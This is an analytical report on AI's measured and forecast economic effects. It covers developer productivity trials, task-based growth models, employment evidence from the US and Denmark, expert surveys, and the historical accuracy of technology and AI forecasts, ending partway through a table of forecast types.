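Programming is one of the things AI models do best, and researchers have measured how AI affects programmers' speed in real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who worked through 246 tasks in the first half of 2025. They had worked on the same software projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

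The trial was small, and the developers in it knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders their work.

A larger experiment began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, it estimated a cut of 4 per cent, with a margin of error from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

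METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. As AI became more useful, fewer developers would agree to work without it for comparison. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

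Other measures give larger numbers but are harder to interpret. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of value. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that researchers' output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier.

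*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individuals kept producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per change all grew several times faster than the gains did. This suggests that some of the gain from writing code more quickly goes into checking and repairing it.

### When some tasks become almost free

The same thing can happen in a whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and call the slow ones "weak links". How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If it is below one, tasks are complements, so even unlimited output of some tasks gives only limited total output.

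A simple calculation shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts produced in each task, which low values pull down strongly. AI makes a share s of the tasks g times more productive, and firms move workers to wherever they are now most useful. The best arrangement puts 1/√g times as much labour on each faster task as on each unchanged one. If x is the labour on each unchanged task, which was 1 before AI, and total labour stays the same, then

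(1 − s)x + sx/√g = 1, so x = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/√g].

Each unchanged task now yields x, and each faster one yields g × x/√g = x√g. The harmonic mean of these amounts is x², so output rises by the factor

[(1 − s) + s/√g]⁻².

| Share of tasks that AI speeds up | Twice as productive | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4.00 |
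| 90% | 1.84 | 6.76 | 27.7 | 100 |

Doubling productivity in half of all tasks raises output more than making productivity unlimited in a tenth of them. So a forecaster may learn more from the first success at a new kind of work than from another jump in an already high score.

The calculation assumes that AI costs nothing, that every firm adopts it, and that anyone can do any task. If workers could not move between tasks, the limit for half of all tasks would be 2 instead of 4. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2 the limit falls from 4 to 2.4, and at 1 there is no limit. The calculation also uses a fixed list of tasks, which leaves out any new product that AI makes possible.

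Computers are an example of weak links. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the user 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research. In their January 2026 draft, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT.

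Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the slow growth depends on a long tail of tasks that resist automation. In the past, machines took over about 2 per cent of tasks each year, and at that rate half the remaining tasks would still need people after 35 years. But a sufficiently general AI could take over the weak links too. The table supports both this objection and the original argument, since the limit rises from 4 to 100 when the share goes from 50 to 90 per cent. The dispute is mostly about how quickly the share will grow, and trends in test scores measure this poorly because developers choose which tasks to test.

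### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. For small improvements, this gives about the same answer as the calculation above. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a figure almost ten times as large.

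| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks for which AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Aghion and Bunel drew on much the same research as Acemoglu. His 19.9 per cent came from a study that rated the tasks in each job, and their 60 per cent from one that rated the abilities a job requires. His 23 per cent was for computer vision at the prices of the time, while they assumed that the cost of computing would fall by 22 per cent a year. To estimate the saving, they included an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had left out because he thought its task was too narrow. None of these choices is unreasonable, but together they change the estimate by a factor of ten.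 Aghion and Bunel considered anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points plausible.

They also made a second estimate without the formula. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the boost from electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the boost from information technology in the United States after 1995. This method avoids measuring tasks, but it assumes that AI's effects will be as large as those of its most successful predecessors.

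Both papers are now history, because they describe the models of 2023 and early 2024. At least three of the four inputs have changed or need new estimates:

- **Exposure.** Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from September 2025, puts about 40 per cent of labour income in exposed work, almost twice Acemoglu's share.
- **Where AI pays.** Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year makes a 22 per cent fall look very cautious. The price of computing is probably no longer the main obstacle for many tasks, though the cost of checking the results may be.
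- **Savings.** The experiments tested early chatbots and code completion, not agents that work alone for hours.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and arrive at up to 0.9 points a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same basic framework to records of what people do with its model Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. People tend to use a chatbot where it helps them most, so savings measured this way may not extend to the rest of their work.

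### Early evidence on jobs

The same productivity gain can raise or lower employment, depending on how much sales grow. If AI lets each worker produce 25 per cent more, employment stays level only if sales also rise by 25 per cent. If lower prices raise sales by 10 per cent, employment falls by 12 per cent, and if they raise sales by 40 per cent, employment grows by 12 per cent.

The best-known American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and find no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they study grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

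The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Firms mostly hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

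An earlier version of this study reported a fall of 13 per cent, based on a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The simpler measure was 15 per cent at the time, so the gap has widened by 4 percentage points in about a year, not by 6.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

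Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots earned no more than similar workers who didn't, and worked the same hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction.

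Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. If AI were replacing young workers inside the firms that use it, those firms should have cut hiring more than others. AI could still have played a role if firms stopped hiring because they expected to use it later, or if they lost business to competitors that already used it. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so they can't show whether AI caused the later widening in the United States.

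Adoption had changed people's work. Among workers whose employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 per cent had used one at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both the tools and training, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent used one daily. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. In firms that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the start of a productivity J-curve, but a technology with small effects could produce a similar pattern.

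### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of expectations about AI's economic effects, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They questioned economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted finished it. They reweighted the economists' answers to correct for some of the resulting bias.

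Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories run by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
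- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, shortens years of research to months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

The survey counted an ability only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. It therefore took as given the first step, from test score to reliable and affordable work. Anyone who expected a small effect in the rapid scenario had to explain it by a later step.

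Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. The next table compares the groups, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts. The growth figures are each group's median forecast for American GDP, which grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025.

| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same if progress is rapid |
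|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the groups thought substantial progress was more likely than not, but none expected growth to change much overall. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.4 or 2.5 per cent. Even with rapid progress, no group's median forecast came near the 30 per cent growth that some writers have discussed.

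Economists expected larger changes in work and wealth.

| Economists' median forecast | Recent value | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050 in the rapid scenario (about 10 million jobs) to AI, and the rest to an ageing population and other trends. These changes have precedents. The richest tenth last owned 80 per cent of American wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

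In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers had. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that displaying past data prominently in the survey may have kept the forecasts close to historical rates.

AI has also advanced since the survey closed. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so they may already have passed the slow scenario's standard for software, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

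### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

People who disagree about AI's economic effects may expect different capabilities, or they may expect the same capabilities to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. They used each person's low, middle and high estimates to construct a full range of outcomes, then combined everyone's ranges. If Y is the outcome and S the scenario, the total variance is

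Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term then divides again into people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another. The results for economists were:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
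|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On these figures, economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. But most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement among them.

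The method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues concede that two people who both imagine rapid progress may be imagining different AI systems, though the written explanations suggest that this was not a large problem. The researchers also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for low and high estimates only for the rapid scenario and overall. But economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 17 per cent or less, and another quarter 60 per cent or more. Their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, so moving 43 points of probability from one scenario to the other would change a growth forecast by about 0.26 percentage points. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts ran from 2 to 3 per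 cent, so correcting for this would probably weaken the finding without reversing it.

The results for 2050 are less reliable because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the method would attribute the resulting difference in their forecasts to their views on economics.

The finding also depends on who took part in the survey. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 per cent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, as the typical economist expected, that 13-point difference changes a growth forecast by 0.13 points. Among people who think it would add 20 points, the same difference would change the forecast by 2.6 points, and their disagreement would be much more about how soon such AI will arrive. Few people with such views seem to have taken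 part.

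## How technology forecasts have scored

It is too early to score the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050, but many older technology forecasts can now be checked. The ones people remember are mostly failures, such as Thomas Watson's doubts about the market for computers. These examples show that well-informed people can be badly wrong about an invention, but not how often they are. Rosenberg calls his discussion "anecdotal" and says he deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the 20th century.

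### Why famous failures are weak evidence

A wrong forecast usually makes a good story only if the invention succeeded. Suppose experts judge 1,000 inventions, of which 50 will succeed, and are right about 80 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures. They will wrongly dismiss 10 inventions that later become famous, and people will keep retelling those mistakes. They will also correctly dismiss 760 that nobody remembers. The experts are right 800 times out of 1,000, but a reader who knows only the ten stories will think they had no foresight. That reader will also think experts usually err by dismissing inventions that succeed, when their more common mistake was to expect success from 190 inventions that failed.

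Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Broadcasting seems the obvious use of radio to anyone who grew up with it, which makes Marconi's mistake look worse than it was. Hindsight can also make a correct forecast look easier than it was.

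### What a fair test needs

A fair test of forecasting needs a complete set of forecasts, including the wrong ones, with wording and dates clear enough to check. It also needs a baseline, such as the score of someone who assumed nothing would change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such tests among forecasts of ten years or more and concluded it was "difficult to learn much of value" from the record.

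Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check (the actual figure was about 370). A 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to score because it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" meant. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but a poor one for someone who claimed to be 90 per cent sure.

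A high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right by predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Forecasters also often had little reason to try hard, because in many of the exercises he examined, nobody seems to have had a definite plan to check the results.

### Scores from 14 to 76 per cent

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected forecasts about the telephone from 1876 to 1940 and compared them with what happened. The best came from people who combined technical knowledge with market analysis, such as Bell and the managers who built the telephone system. But those managers could also help their own forecasts come true, and a study of one successful invention can't show how well people judge inventions that fail.

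A broader test uses a list from 1967, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (hard to believe anybody had made it). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

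About 45 of the hundred innovations passed, far fewer than Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They listed less likely innovations separately, with probabilities that work out at between 17 and 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

The Brier score shows how costly such overconfidence is. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90 per cent chance, their score was

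0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45.

Someone who gave every item on the list a 50 per cent chance would have had a Brier score of 0.25. But Kahn and Wiener also had to think of the items, such as satellite broadcasting, in 1967, and the Brier score doesn't measure that. We can't tell how impressive the list was, because nobody polled other experts at the time about the same hundred items.

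*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule about dates. It allowed an error of up to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in any advanced country had tested, offered for sale or used a complete system, even experimentally.

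Kott and Perconti also describe a small 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average rating of 2 or better from eight experts | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
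| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health exercise | 18 yes-or-no predictions, 30 years ahead | Prediction came true | 72% |

The mental health exercise has the clearest baseline, because coin flips would get about half of such predictions right. They would get 13 or more of the 18 right about 5 per cent of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill.

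Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent may come from the scoring rules. If someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, because the technology was available by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the technology came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions that were too vague to assess, and turned "possible, if research goes well" into a plain statement that the technology would exist.

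Military technology may also be unusually predictable, since an army that expects a weapon may fund its development. Kott and Perconti scored only technologies that somebody had predicted. They consider failing to predict a technology as serious an error as making a false prediction, but they did not try to count those failures, and most studies of this kind don't either.

### The dispute over futurists

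Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on hundreds of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. The research company Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored every prediction it could find. Among unambiguous predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent.

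Karnofsky considers this respectable for casual predictions, especially Asimov's, many of which were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, though he also expected vehicles to hover a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concedes that he has no numerical standard for a good score. He also has a stake in the answer, because he argues elsewhere that forecasts of advanced AI should be taken seriously.

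Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He scored the futurists on a Wikipedia list, and the most accurate of those with enough checkable predictions was right 10 per cent of the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent.

Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader. He has claimed to be right 86 per cent of the time, but Luu scored him at 7 per cent on a list of predictions that an admirer had cited as proof of his accuracy. In other reviews that Karnofsky cites, about half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019 were. Some of the variation arises because the reviews cover different predictions, but the scores of 86 and 7 per cent cannot both be fair.

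The two authors also chose different people. Futurists may become well known partly because they predict dramatic changes, which are less likely to happen. At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. His record shows good judgement about which claims to reject, but someone who followed his method would rarely predict a large change before it was nearly certain.

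Luu found better forecasters among people with deep knowledge of one field. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's executives foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would rival the operating system. But Luu picked these people because he remembered them as being right, which he admits could bias the comparison. Yegge was also mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

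Luu's account of why the futurists failed is more persuasive than his comparison of scores. Many of them applied one big idea to everything and did not study their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual increase at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil started from an inflated trend and assumed it would accelerate.

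### Which kinds of forecast did better

Arb labelled predictions about what technology would be able to do separately from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so its data allow a rough comparison between forecasts of capability and forecasts of effects. The last column below shows each writer's total minus the capability predictions.

| Writer | Capability predictions correct | Economic and cultural predictions correct |
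|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on capability. But the table does not adjust for difficulty, and many of Clarke's correct predictions were cautious, such as his prediction that uncrewed spacecraft would reach the planets before people did. The table is also weak evidence of how well they predicted timing, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb had to fill one in.

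Fye and colleagues' results suggest that timing was hard even for forecasters who gave a date. The forecasters they studied were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, which counts against the common belief that people always expect technology too soon. Forecasts of how fast a technology spreads may be more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite a project that predicted when technologies would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrial countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically off by only one to three years, but the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to judge when a technology had reached 30 per cent.

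Forecasts of a technology's uses are the hardest to score, because a list of predicted uses doesn't show which ones were missed. One of the four forecasts Albright rated highest was that lasers would have many applications, including measurement, communication, cutting and welding. Kahn and Wiener wrote this about seven years after the first laser, so the laser's uses were easier to foresee than Rosenberg's story about the patent lawyers suggests. But they did not mention surgery, printing or recorded music, and the forecast still got full marks under Albright's method.

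Accuracy varied widely by subject. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for forecasts on technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those on weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts on computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

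Albright suggested that computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This fits the evidence that such trends often continue. It less clearly explains the military results, because some of the weapon forecasts contradicted one another and could not all be right, whatever happened to the technology. One author expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform.

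Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, and asking experts was best for predicting whether it would. However, quantitative methods require data, and technologies with long, regular records may be easier to predict by any method. Researchers would have to assign methods to questions at random to separate the effect of the method from that of the technology, and Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to identify what makes forecasts accurate. Forecasts with long horizons can still be accurate. The military predictions did well at 20 to 30 years, under a scoring rule that didn't penalize them when technologies arrived early.

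### How forecasts of AI have done

Recent forecasts of AI avoid several of these problems because their organisers wrote precise questions and asked for probabilities. The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants, some experts in particular risks and the rest superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI later achieved.

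| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve in general was likely to be wrong about all four results.

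Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply too cautious about new technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

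Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored the rules. They would do worse on a question about a technology whose trend was about to change.

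The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a better test. Every month it collects forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects from 339 experts (Connacher Murphy, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). So far it has shown more about how forecasters disagree than about how accurate they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts of scores on AI research tests were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

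A median can therefore misrepresent what the panel thinks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about a summary of when panellists expected AI to beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel first repeated one of its original questions in 2026. The panel's record of revisions is therefore still short.

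The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the industry, has a longer record but grades its own predictions. Of 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. Most were about specific events within twelve months, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. A hit rate of 53 per cent is better than it sounds if most such events are unlikely, but nobody can measure how much better without probabilities.

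### Moving dates

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have both overestimated and underestimated it. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75 per cent.

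By then the project's dates were later than the scenario's. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of late 2029 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace programmers.

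The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

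The AI Futures Project based its change largely on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. If AI accounted for about 80 per cent of that acceleration, it alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8), five months ahead of the scenario. But METR's estimate was rough, and Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned that their model might contain errors.

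In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next, to 2047. Forecasts made with several different methods have shifted towards earlier dates, and they consider this stronger evidence than any one method gives. However, forecasters read the same test results and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

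A run of revisions in one direction can itself be a sign of error. If P is the probability someone gives today to an event before 2029, and P′ is the probability she will give next year, good use of evidence requires

P = E[P′],

where E means the average over everything she might learn in between. Someone who expects to raise her forecast next year should raise it now. Real evidence can still move a careful forecaster the same way several times, as tossing a coin can produce several heads in a row. The AI Futures Project's revisions are less suspicious on this count, because they went later before they went earlier.

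### Were forecasts of effects wrong in the same way?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores, but experts overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers in the early 2025 trial. Before the trial, machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time the programmers' tasks took by 38 per cent, and economists predicted 39 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. This was one small trial of early tools, so it is much weaker evidence than a large set of resolved forecasts would be. Forecasts of adoption have been too low at least once, when OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would try ChatGPT.

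Researchers have brought forward their forecasts for effects as well as for capability. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. This revision was larger than the one for capability, but it still left 69 years between machines that could outperform people at every task and the automation of all jobs. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the survey questions, which can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years.

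Almost no forecasts of AI's wider economic effects can be checked yet. The tournament's resolved AI questions were about test scores and other signs of technical progress. Its questions about how many people work and how much of the American economy consists of software and information services can't be resolved until 2030.

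## The range of possible futures and how to state it

A claim about the economy in 2030 can be any of four kinds of statement, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | Growth in 2030 will be 3 per cent. | The outcome will be close to this value. |
| Probability distribution | There is an 80 per cent chance of growth between 1 and 5 per cent. | Each range of outcomes has this chance. |
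| Conditional forecast | If AI does half of all office work by 2030, growth will be 8 per cent. | This result would follow from that condition. |
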